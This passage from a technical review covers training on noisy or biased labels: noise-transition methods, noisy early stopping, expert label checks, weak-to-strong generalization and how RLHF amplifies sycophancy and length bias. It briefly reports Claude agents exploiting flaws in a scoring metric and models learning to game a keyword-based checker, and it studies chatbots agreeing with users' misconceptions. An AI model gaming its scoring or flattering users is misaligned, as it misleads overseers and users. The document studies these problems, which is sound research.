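Bai and colleagues describe a less restrictive assumption by Xia and colleagues, under which annotators make mistakes about parts of an input. The matrix of error rates for a whole image is then a combination of the matrices for its parts. Suppose the flip rate for a photograph of a cat is the average of the rates for fur and bare skin, weighted by how much of each it shows. Fully furred cats have a flip rate of 5%. Half-shaved cats, whose veterinary records confirm that they are cats, have a flip rate of 45%. The rate for bare skin must then be 85%, because the average of 5% and 85% is 45%. A Sphynx is all bare skin, so its flip rate is also 85%. The threshold for calling it a cat therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.075, and its noisy posterior of 0.15 is now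 high enough to classify it as a cat.

This works only because some of the partly bare animals had known classes and annotators reacted to bare skin in the same way on every animal. If annotators easily recognise a shaved tabby but have never seen a Sphynx, the estimated error rate for bare skin will be far too low for the Sphynx. The assumption lets a method apply error rates from one kind of input to another, but the method still needs examples with known classes to estimate those rates.

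On the mislabelled subclasses of CIFAR-100, methods of this type did at best slightly better than ordinary training, and often did worse. At 20% noise, the part-based method reached 64.41%, against 65.23% for ordinary training. Bai and colleagues also inspected the matrix estimated by VolMinNet, which uses one matrix for the whole dataset. They had moved labels from each class to only one other class, but the estimated errors were spread across all the classes. They suggest that many of these methods struggle because they rely on early stopping to estimate the matrix.

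Correcting for the wrong error model can also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with Chen and colleagues' synthetic errors at a 40% noise rate, a correction based on a single matrix gave 71.12% accuracy, compared with 75.68% without correction.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping normally measures accuracy during training on a validation set of held-out examples, and labeling these correctly costs money. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, ask whether held-out examples with noisy labels are good enough. Their procedure saves the model whenever its accuracy on the noisy validation set reaches a new high, and stops training after a fixed number of epochs without improvement.

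They call label noise *class-preserving* if it meets the immunity condition, meaning that the most likely noisy label is the most likely true class at every input. For symmetric noise with $c$ classes, this requires a noise rate $\eta$ below $(c-1)/c$. The error measured on noisy labels is then

$$\text{noisy error}=\eta+\Big(1-\frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\Big)\times\text{clean error}.$$

With two classes, this is Angluin and Laird's formula for a rule's disagreement with randomly flipped labels. The factor in brackets is positive, so with enough validation data the model with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise, where the factor is 0.6. The accuracies after each epoch lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

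When the noise rate varies between inputs, a noisy validation set may not pick the better of two models, even if the noise is class-preserving. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of inputs, all of them in a region where 40% of labels are wrong. Its mistakes add $0.1\times(1-2\times0.4)=0.02$ to the noisy error. Another model is wrong on only 4% of inputs, all correctly labelled, so its mistakes add 0.04. The first model scores better on the noisy validation set, although it makes more than twice as many real mistakes. Toner and Storkey's theory accordingly supports the method only for symmetric noise, but in their experiments it also worked well with standard forms of non-uniform noise and with six loss functions. A noisy validation set therefore seems a reasonable choice when errors are scattered.

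Toner and Storkey's examples of noise that isn't class-preserving include a dataset in which wolves are more likely to get the label "dog" than "wolf". When annotators make this mistake consistently, a validation set they label also contains it, so a model scores higher for repeating it.

In the linear example from the previous section, the model with the weaker Sphynx feature ($m=1$) began to classify Sphynxes as dogs at $t\approx20$. On a validation set from the same annotators, with 5% Sphynxes and four fifths of them labelled "dog", its measured accuracy would rise from 96% before that point to 99% after it, while its true accuracy would fall from 100% to 95%. A stopping rule based on the noisy validation accuracy would save the later, worse model if it ran for long enough.

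A stopping rule with low patience might end training during the plateau at 96% and keep the better model. That would be luck, because on real data small improvements elsewhere would probably keep training going.

### Checking a small set of labels

Correct labels from someone who knows what a Sphynx is settle the question directly, and for a suspected group it takes surprisingly few. Suppose an expert checks $n$ randomly chosen examples from the group. The aim is to tell a group with an acceptable error rate of 10% from one with an error rate of 60%, where the wrong label has a majority. If each checked label is wrong with probability $e$, the chance of finding exactly $k$ wrong labels is

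$$\binom nk e^k(1-e)^{n-k}.$$

Summing these chances for $e=0.1$ and $e=0.6$ gives the two ways to reach the wrong conclusion:

| Labels checked | Reject the group at | False alarm if 10% are wrong | Miss if 60% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or more errors | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 4 or more errors | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 5 or more errors | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 18 | 6 or more errors | 0.6% | 0.6% |

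Eighteen checks are enough to keep both risks below 1%, whether the group has 200 members or 200,000. The number depends heavily on how far apart the two error rates are. Telling 45% from 55% with the same reliability would take roughly 540 checks. But a group that close to an even split has no strong majority for either label, so the harm from misjudging it is less clear than for the Sphynxes.

The calculation assumes that the checks come from within the group. A uniform sample of the whole dataset is a poor way to find members of a small group. If Sphynxes make up 2% of the photographs, 100 random checks include two of them on average and have a 13% chance of including none. Collecting 18 Sphynxes would take about 900 checks on average. If Sphynxes make up only 0.2% of the photographs, the chance that 100 checks include none rises to 82%.

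A uniform sample can also contain systematic errors without revealing the pattern. In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs with a noise rate of 6.7%, 100 random checks would find about seven errors, of which perhaps two would be Sphynxes. Those two would look like ordinary carelessness. The sample would give a reasonably good estimate of the overall noise rate, but little reason to suspect that annotators mislabel 90% of one breed.

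Sampling by group makes better use of the same 900 checks, for example by spending 18 on each of 50 groups. If all 50 groups had an acceptable error rate of 10%, the expected number of false alarms would be about 0.3 in total. The groups might come from recorded information, such as breed, hospital or annotator, or from clusters of a trained network's features. With clusters, NoiseCluster's first three steps could produce the groups and an expert could decide which are mislabelled, so the method would no longer rely on the largest cluster being correct.

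The expert's answers can then correct far more labels than the expert has seen. If the checked members of a cluster are all cats, relabelling the whole cluster corrects the label of every Sphynx in it. In a mixed cluster of 60% cats and 40% dogs, all labelled "dog", relabelling it all as "cat" would only reduce the noise rate from 60% to 40%, so it would be better to split the cluster or check each label. If the Sphynxes are scattered among several clusters of dogs, checking by cluster has much the same weakness as uniform sampling, and somebody would have to suspect hairless cats in particular and search for them.

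## Language models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels (2023 to 2026)

Checking labels works only where somebody knows the right answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) addresses tasks where nobody may know them, such as deciding whether a million lines of code from a future AI system are safe to run. People's labels for such tasks would probably contain consistent mistakes. A model trained on those labels might be capable of more accurate answers, so it could either correct the mistakes or copy them.

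Their experiments at OpenAI put a small language model in place of the people. They finetuned this *supervisor* on true labels for some task, which means training an already pretrained model further, and had it label new examples. They then finetuned a larger *student* on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of the larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

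$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only imitates its supervisor has a PGR of zero. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR with ordinary finetuning | What helped most |
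|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to produce the replies, without using the preferences |

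The confidence loss had the largest effect. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. Like early-learning regularization, it therefore helps only if those predictions are better than the labels.

### Early stopping and copied errors

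When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Memorization of individual labels is unlikely to explain the fall, because training had not yet repeated any example. The student must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples. The systematic part of the noisy label, $s(x)$, has the same effect in the linear model.

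Stopping at the best moment according to the true labels raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot replies and 15 on the language questions. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because the supervisor lacks true labels. Stopping according to the supervisor's labels captured only about 5 of the 15 points on the language questions. Toner and Storkey's noisy validation sets worked well for scattered errors, but here the validation labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also recommends against training the student for too long, but it does not solve the problem of knowing when to stop.

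Agreement rates give more direct evidence that students copy their supervisors' errors. A student that made none of its supervisor's mistakes could agree with it at most as often as the supervisor was right. In all three tasks, students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors more often than that. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited data. They would expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

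### Making the errors easier to imitate

If that explanation is right, errors that are easier to imitate should do more damage. Burns and colleagues tested this first with linear classifiers on features that a language model had computed for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels.

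They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to an imitable supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy returned to about the supervisor's level but did not approach the ceiling. The student had averaged away the remainder $\xi$ and kept the systematic part.

Full-finetuning experiments compared several sets of labels with identical error rates. When the errors came from a real supervisor, the student often improved at first and then began to copy them. When all the errors fell on the longest questions, the student learned to copy them much faster. When the errors were random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

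The most extreme test added a sentence stating the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could predict its training labels by reading that sentence. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In practice, questions don't include the supervisor's answer, but a student that can work out that answer has almost the same shortcut.

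### When neighbours correct a label

A student can correct some of its teacher's errors even when those errors contain no randomness. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher that always gives the same input the same label. In their example, a rule labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. It leaves other reviews unlabeled.

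The explanation depends on *neighbours*, which here are paraphrases of a review. Suppose a negative review calls a film "an incredible waste of time", so the rule labels it positive. Its paraphrases might say "a horrible waste of time", which the rule labels correctly. A student that gives all the paraphrases the same answer can't reproduce the wrong label without also misclassifying the reviews that the rule labelled correctly.

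To turn this into a bound, take all the labelled reviews with the same true class, and let $\alpha<\tfrac12$ be the share that the rule gets wrong. Suppose the student is right on a share $g$ of the correctly labelled reviews and a share $h$ of the wrongly labelled ones. The *expansion* condition requires that any large set containing a share $g$ of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours among at least a share $cg$ of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, then $h\ge cg$. Its disagreement with the rule, $d$, and its true error, $e$, are

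$$d=(1-\alpha)(1-g)+\alpha h,\qquad e=(1-\alpha)(1-g)+\alpha(1-h).$$

Eliminating $g$ and $h$ gives

$$e\le\alpha-d+\frac{2(1-\alpha)(d-c\alpha)}{1-\alpha-c\alpha}.$$

Lang and colleagues' theory also covers students that treat most, but not all, neighbours alike. They tested it on reviews from IMDb, a film website, using a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The bounds and the student's errors below are the worst of five runs.

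| True class | Rule's error $\alpha$ | Measured expansion $c$ | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference. The measured $c$ is only an estimate, because finding the worst possible set of reviews is computationally intractable. Whether the student corrects errors depends on its features as well as the labels. A student that only counts words could give "incredible" a large positive weight and "horrible" a large negative one, which would reproduce the rule with all its errors.

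Lang and colleagues' result also relies on correct labels being the local majority, but among paraphrases rather than along gradient directions. Unlike the early-learning result, it holds for a fully trained student, because that student cannot separate a wrongly labelled example from its neighbours. Early stopping was unnecessary for the same reason in Li and colleagues' clusters of identical inputs.

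The condition can fail in the earlier example of 2,000 cats, which include 180 mislabelled Sphynxes. If the Sphynxes are neighbours only of each other, no ordinary cat has a mislabelled neighbour, so $c=0$. The bound then becomes $\alpha+d$, which no longer guarantees that the student improves on its teacher.

### Improvement as misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the improvement without neighbours. They call the student's remaining error on its supervisor's labels the *misfit*, and prove that it is a lower bound on how much the student improves. Write $f^*$ for the truth, $f_w$ for the supervisor and $f_s$ for the trained student. With squared error,

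$$E\big[(f_s-f^*)^2\big]\le E\big[(f_w-f^*)^2\big]-E\big[(f_s-f_w)^2\big].$$

The proof is geometric and requires the functions the student can learn to form a convex set, as they do when finetuning changes only a final linear layer. Training finds the function in this set closest to the supervisor. If the true function is also in the set, the lines from the student to the true function and to the supervisor meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows as in Pythagoras's theorem.

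Suppose a dataset contains 900 ordinary cats, 100 Sphynxes and 1,000 dogs, with cats coded as +1 and dogs as −1. The supervisor labels every Sphynx "dog", so its mean squared error is $0.05\times2^2=0.2$. A student whose only feature separates cats from dogs settles on outputs of $\pm0.9$. Its misfit to the supervisor's labels is 0.19 and its true error is 0.01, which is the difference between 0.2 and 0.19. A student with a second feature for hairlessness does worse because it can represent the supervisor's mistake on Sphynxes. It fits the labels perfectly, so its misfit is zero and its true error is 0.2, the same as the supervisor's.

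Misfit therefore indicates improvement only if the student's features can express the truth but cannot fully express the supervisor's mistakes. In World B, where the Sphynx counts as a dog, the student with one feature has the same misfit of 0.19, but all of it is the student's own error. The theorem excludes World B by assumption, and the supervisor's labels are not enough to check whether that assumption holds.

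In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the improvement closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theorem to classification with cross-entropy. For language models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that much of the improvement depends on the supervisor and the student having learned different things. This agrees with the theorem, since a student that shares its supervisor's mistakes has no misfit and so no predicted improvement.

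### Supervisors that rely on the background

The supervisors above make whatever mistakes a small model happens to make. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors with a known bias, such as classifying birds partly by their background. Birds in unusual surroundings, the minority group, make up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the supervisor's training data and a share $\eta_u$ of the images the supervisor labels for the student.

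Their theory is simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. On a balanced test set, and with plenty of images for the student, the errors are proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } p+(\tfrac12-\eta_\ell)^2m,\qquad \text{student: } 1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2m.$$

Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the groups, and $m$ measures how sharply that representation separates them. If $\eta_u=\eta_\ell$, the student always does better than the supervisor. If the supervisor's data had 40% minority images and the student's have 10%, the two bias terms are $0.01m$ and $0.09m$, and the student does worse once $m$ exceeds $12.5(p-1)$. More images labelled by the same supervisor would not help.

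Liu, Dong and Lei then trained classifiers on frozen features from pretrained vision models. When the supervisor was trained on the original biased data, in which 5% of the Waterbirds images belonged to the minority group, students outperformed the supervisor if their own images had the same imbalance, but the improvement shrank as their images became more balanced. This is surprising because balancing the groups is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. A likely reason is that balanced data contain more of the images the supervisor gets wrong.

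Retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises contradicting the labels less severely, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased, this selection tended to discard minority images, and probably many wrong labels with them. These experiments used image models, so they are indirect evidence about language models.

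In reinforcement learning, a language model's supervisor is often a checker, either a program or another model, that rewards answers it judges correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), if the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, they multiply the training signal by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects. With rates of 10% and 20%, the signal shrinks to 70% of its size and keeps its direction, just as class-conditional noise shrinks the noisy posterior. A checker that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword is more dangerous, because the model can learn to write the keyword more often, making the error more frequent as training goes on. Annotators' mistakes on photographs don't grow like this, because the photographs are fixed in advance.

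### Random and consistent false answers

Pretraining text contains wrong answers too. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each problem type in another.

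The usual test compares the probability a model gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one particular wrong solution, which exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split equally among ten forms of the error. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so it passes the test without preferring the truth. Krestnikov therefore divided the correct solution's probability by the total probability of the correct solution and every wrong one that the error generator could produce. The same model scores 50% on this measure.

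For the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution's share was 59.0% when errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one rule (49.3% on problems where the two solutions had equal length). The model therefore modestly favoured correct answers over random errors, but not over consistent ones. The usual test gave 87.4% for random errors. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on this corpus, though the measure is biased downwards for them.

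In a third kind of corpus, used only with larger models, the wrong answers varied but were predictable. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets was added to the result.

| Errors in the training text | Correct share, 418 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Varied but predictable | 44.7% | 43.7% |

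In a model of 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer that the rule selected, with 65.1% of the probability that the two shared, so the last row doesn't mean that the models came to prefer the falsehood. The low overall share may reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic. Krestnikov has no explanation for an exception to the main pattern, in which the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% when a single false rule altered only the first multiplication in a derivation.

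Consistent errors do more harm when they outnumber correct solutions. When 60% of the solutions in a corpus followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. These results come from small models trained on artificial problems, and from a single-author preprint whose author has withdrawn some claims made in the first version. But they are consistent with the theory of the noisy posterior, and they give little reason to expect that a model trained to predict text will favour the truth over a consistent falsehood that is equally common.

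### What pretraining contributes

The hopeful argument is that a large pretrained model already has the right concept, so the supervisor's labels only need to identify it. This argument is serious in the Sphynx case. The labels can't distinguish World A from World B, but a model pretrained on the many texts that describe the Sphynx as a cat has the outside information needed to do so.

Burns and colleagues' results offer some support. Finetuning on a weak supervisor's labels made the true answers easier to read from the student's internal features. A linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy with the original model's features and 78% with the finetuned model's features, while full finetuning on true labels reached 82%. Bai and colleagues' networks also kept the distinction between whales and fish after learning to label both as "fish". But in both cases, researchers needed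 true labels to recover this information.

Pretraining may also lead models to represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked each reported event as true or false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events occurred independently. A model that tracks whether a text has been accurate so far can therefore predict the rest better.

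But the same regularity rewards a model for learning who is likely to be wrong, and about what. A model pretrained on human writing may represent both the truth and what people would say well. The supervisor's labels usually match the truth, but they always match what this supervisor would say. Under the condition derived earlier from Fazla and Hashemi's theorem, the student learns the truth first only if the truth is a stronger feature than the supervisor's likely answer, by a margin that grows with the noise rate.

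Burns and colleagues acknowledge that imitation was probably harder for their students than it would be for a model with human supervisors, because their students had not been pretrained to predict what a much smaller model would say. They also point out that the pretraining text probably contained human answers to questions like the ones in their tests, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. One small experiment avoids this second problem by using an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy to supervise a vision model pretrained without labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%.

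The right concept also has to stand out from the alternatives. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for training a model without outside labels. In one test, the intended rule was that a poem is better if it mentions the sun, but the model's instructions were only to judge which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. It surely had a concept of the sun, but nothing in the task indicated that mentioning it made a poem better.

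More recent work has greatly raised the PGR on one task. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat data, using a 4-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter supervisor. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, then reached 0.97 after five more days. This suggests the student already had almost everything it needed. But calculating the PGR requires true labels, so the search for better methods had feedback that a supervisor with consistent blind spots could not provide. Anthropic also reports that the agents sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production.

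The hopeful argument is most convincing when a supervisor's mistake is unusual and most text contradicts it, as with the Sphynx. It is much weaker for mistakes most people share, because the pretraining text repeats them. Burns and colleagues suggest a more realistic test in which third graders supervise a strong model. Even that test might be too easy, because adults have written plenty of text that corrects the mistakes children that age make.

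## Consistent human rater errors in preference training

The students in those experiments learned from labels for questions with known answers. Chatbots also learn from people's choices between two answers, often with no record of which one was really better. If most raters share a preference, such as one for answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns that preference as part of what makes an answer good.

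### From ratings to a trained chatbot

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a chatbot on these choices in two stages. First, a *reward model* learns to score answers in a way that fits the raters' choices. Then further training adjusts the chatbot, called the *policy*, to give answers that score highly.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If $R(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the probability $P$ that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ satisfies

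$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=R(y)-R(y').$$

Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer.

The second stage maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution for a single question. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the trained policy gives it with probability

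$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. At $\beta=0$ the chatbot has not changed.

### A shared bias becomes part of the reward

Let $r(y)$ be the quality of an answer and $b(y)$ the extra credit that all raters give it for something unrelated to quality. Raters who choose by the sum of the two produce the log odds

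$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\big[r(y)+b(y)\big]-\big[r(y')+b(y')\big].$$

The reward model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the raters' probabilities. With enough data and flexibility, the model therefore learns $R=r+b$, plus a constant for each question that cancels in every comparison.

Suppose a user writes that bats are blind and asks for comments. One answer corrects the user and has a quality of 1. The other agrees and has a quality of 0, but raters add 1.3 to its score for agreeing. It therefore leads by 0.3, and 57% of raters prefer it. The standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.2 after 100 comparisons and about 0.02 after 10,000, so the added comparisons make the reward model's wrong ranking far more statistically certain.

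Random slips do much less harm. If the raters had no bias but pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, the share who appeared to prefer the agreeing answer would rise from 27% to 32%. Most would still appear to prefer the correction, just as random flips leave the best classifier unchanged.

As with World A and World B, the comparisons can't show whether raters have a bias of 1.3 or the agreeing answer really is better by 0.3, because both produce the same choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) also argues that, for reward models in general, preference data may not distinguish a feature that matters from one that merely accompanies quality.

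### Averaging more raters

Hiring more raters per answer helps only with the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose $m$ raters each score an answer, and each score is the true quality plus a shared bias $b$ plus an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The random errors partly cancel in the average, but the bias doesn't, so the expected squared error is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

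With a shared bias of $b=0.3$ and random error with standard deviation $\sigma=1$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ ratings, $b^2+\sigma^2/n$, is 1.09 for one rater, 0.19 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. It never falls below $b^2=0.09$. With twelve or more raters, the bias contributes more than the random error does.

Majority voting can make consistent rater errors more frequent. In the example about bats, a single rater prefers the agreeing answer 57% of the time. A panel of five prefers it 64% of the time, and a panel of 101 prefers it 93% of the time. The larger panel looks more reliable because its verdicts are more consistent.

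### Stopping the policy's training early

In the policy's training, quality has no head start over a shared bias, because the reward $r+b$ includes both from the first step.

For a small $\beta$, the factor $e^{\beta R}$ is close to $1+\beta R$. Dividing by the average of this factor changes the probability of each answer by a factor of about $1+\beta(R-E[R])$, where the average $E[R]$ is over the starting model's answers. The average of any property $g$ of the answers then changes by

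$$\Delta E[g]\approx\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,R),$$

as Shapira and colleagues show. Setting $R=r+b$ and letting $g$ be first the bias and then the quality gives

$$\Delta E[b]\approx\beta\big(\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,b)\big),\qquad \Delta E[r]\approx\beta\big(\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,b)\big).$$

If quality has a variance of 1, bias has a variance of 0.25, and the two are unrelated, average bias rises a quarter as much as average quality. Halving $\beta$ halves both increases, so their ratio stays the same. Stopping early therefore limits how far the policy moves without changing its direction.

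Biased raters don't always make the chatbot more biased than it was at the start. If the covariance in this example is −0.3, because flattering answers tend to be worse, the average bias falls slightly while quality improves. If the variances are also swapped, so that answers differ more in flattery than in quality, quality falls from the first step.

These formulas describe the first small step of an idealised policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Further training can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Agreeing answers score only 0.4 on average, so training at first makes the policy agree less. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.5, the few answers that score 4 gain enough probability to push agreement above its starting level. Stopping early would help here only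 because the average reward already favoured correction.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, then fitted a regression to predict the raters' choices from those features.

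The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The bias towards agreement was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

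Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates its bias toward agreement, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, while the persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

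Crowd-workers showed a similar pattern. Five of them judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not written the questions and had no stake in the misconceptions, so a wish to have their own views confirmed can't fully explain their choices, and some were probably persuaded by the other response.

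Training on such a reward increases sycophancy in some cases but not in others. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, two of the three forms they measured became less common. The covariance formula allows for both outcomes.

Shapira and colleagues tested this more directly. For each question containing a user's mistaken view, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

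In the Bradley-Terry model, the average score depends on average log odds, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If agreeing answers win 55% of the votes in nine pairs but only 2% in a tenth, the average log odds are −0.21, and the reward favours correction even though agreement won nine of the ten pairs. Raters therefore have a large influence, but only on questions where they clearly recognise a falsehood.

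Sycophancy has causes other than raters' choices. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every version with later training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training normally includes supervised finetuning on example conversations as well as preference training, so the result doesn't show that raters' preferences cause the whole effect.

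### Length

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that they chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time in *WebGPT*, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. But when a reward model was trained on these comparisons, its scores for answers to the same question correlated with length at 0.72.

After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Singhal and colleagues compared the scores of answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained, so nearly all of it had come from longer answers.

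They also tripled the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which works much like stopping training early. Average length rose only to 120 tokens, but length still accounted for about 85% of the smaller improvement. On a second dataset, with artificially generated preferences, length's share of the improvement rose from 73% to 81% under the stronger penalty. The stronger penalty limited how much longer the answers got, but didn't shift training towards other qualities.

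The reward model relied on length as an easy feature. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence in each comparison over several epochs and found that it remained unsure about most pairs. Raters had usually chosen the longer answer in the pairs it confidently got right, and the shorter answer in the pairs it confidently got wrong. Sample selection that kept only low-loss comparisons would therefore tend to discard the evidence against the rule that longer is better.

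Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had uneven results. When Singhal and colleagues did this with WebGPT, the correlation with length nearly disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Balancing worked much better on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferences came from users' upvotes. The chatbot trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers than the standard one, and a simulated panel of judges preferred them 57% of the time.

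### Slips, disagreements and errors

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) finds that the answers people choose are generally longer than those they reject, but warns against attributing the choices to length alone, since people may want the extra detail.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which longer answers scored higher because they covered more of the grading criteria. Six language models graded answers against lists of criteria. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was typically between 0.60 and 0.74. But writers who averaged about 520 characters scored no better overall than writers who averaged about 230. Human raters without explicit criteria might behave differently from these judges.

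Three things can make a rater's choice differ from what a researcher expected. A *slip* is a random mistake that the same rater probably wouldn't repeat. A *legitimate disagreement* comes from different needs or values, as when a rater who knows the facts prefers a two-line answer to a page-long one. An *error* is a judgement that the rater would change on learning the relevant facts, such as preferring an answer because it wrongly says that bats are blind.

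Averaging across raters removes random mistakes but also hides real disagreements. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and each group chooses its preferred length with log odds of 1. Short answers then win 55% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model learns log odds of 0.19 in their favour, which describes neither group. Treating the minority's choices as label errors would erase a real preference, whereas asking users which length they want could satisfy both groups.

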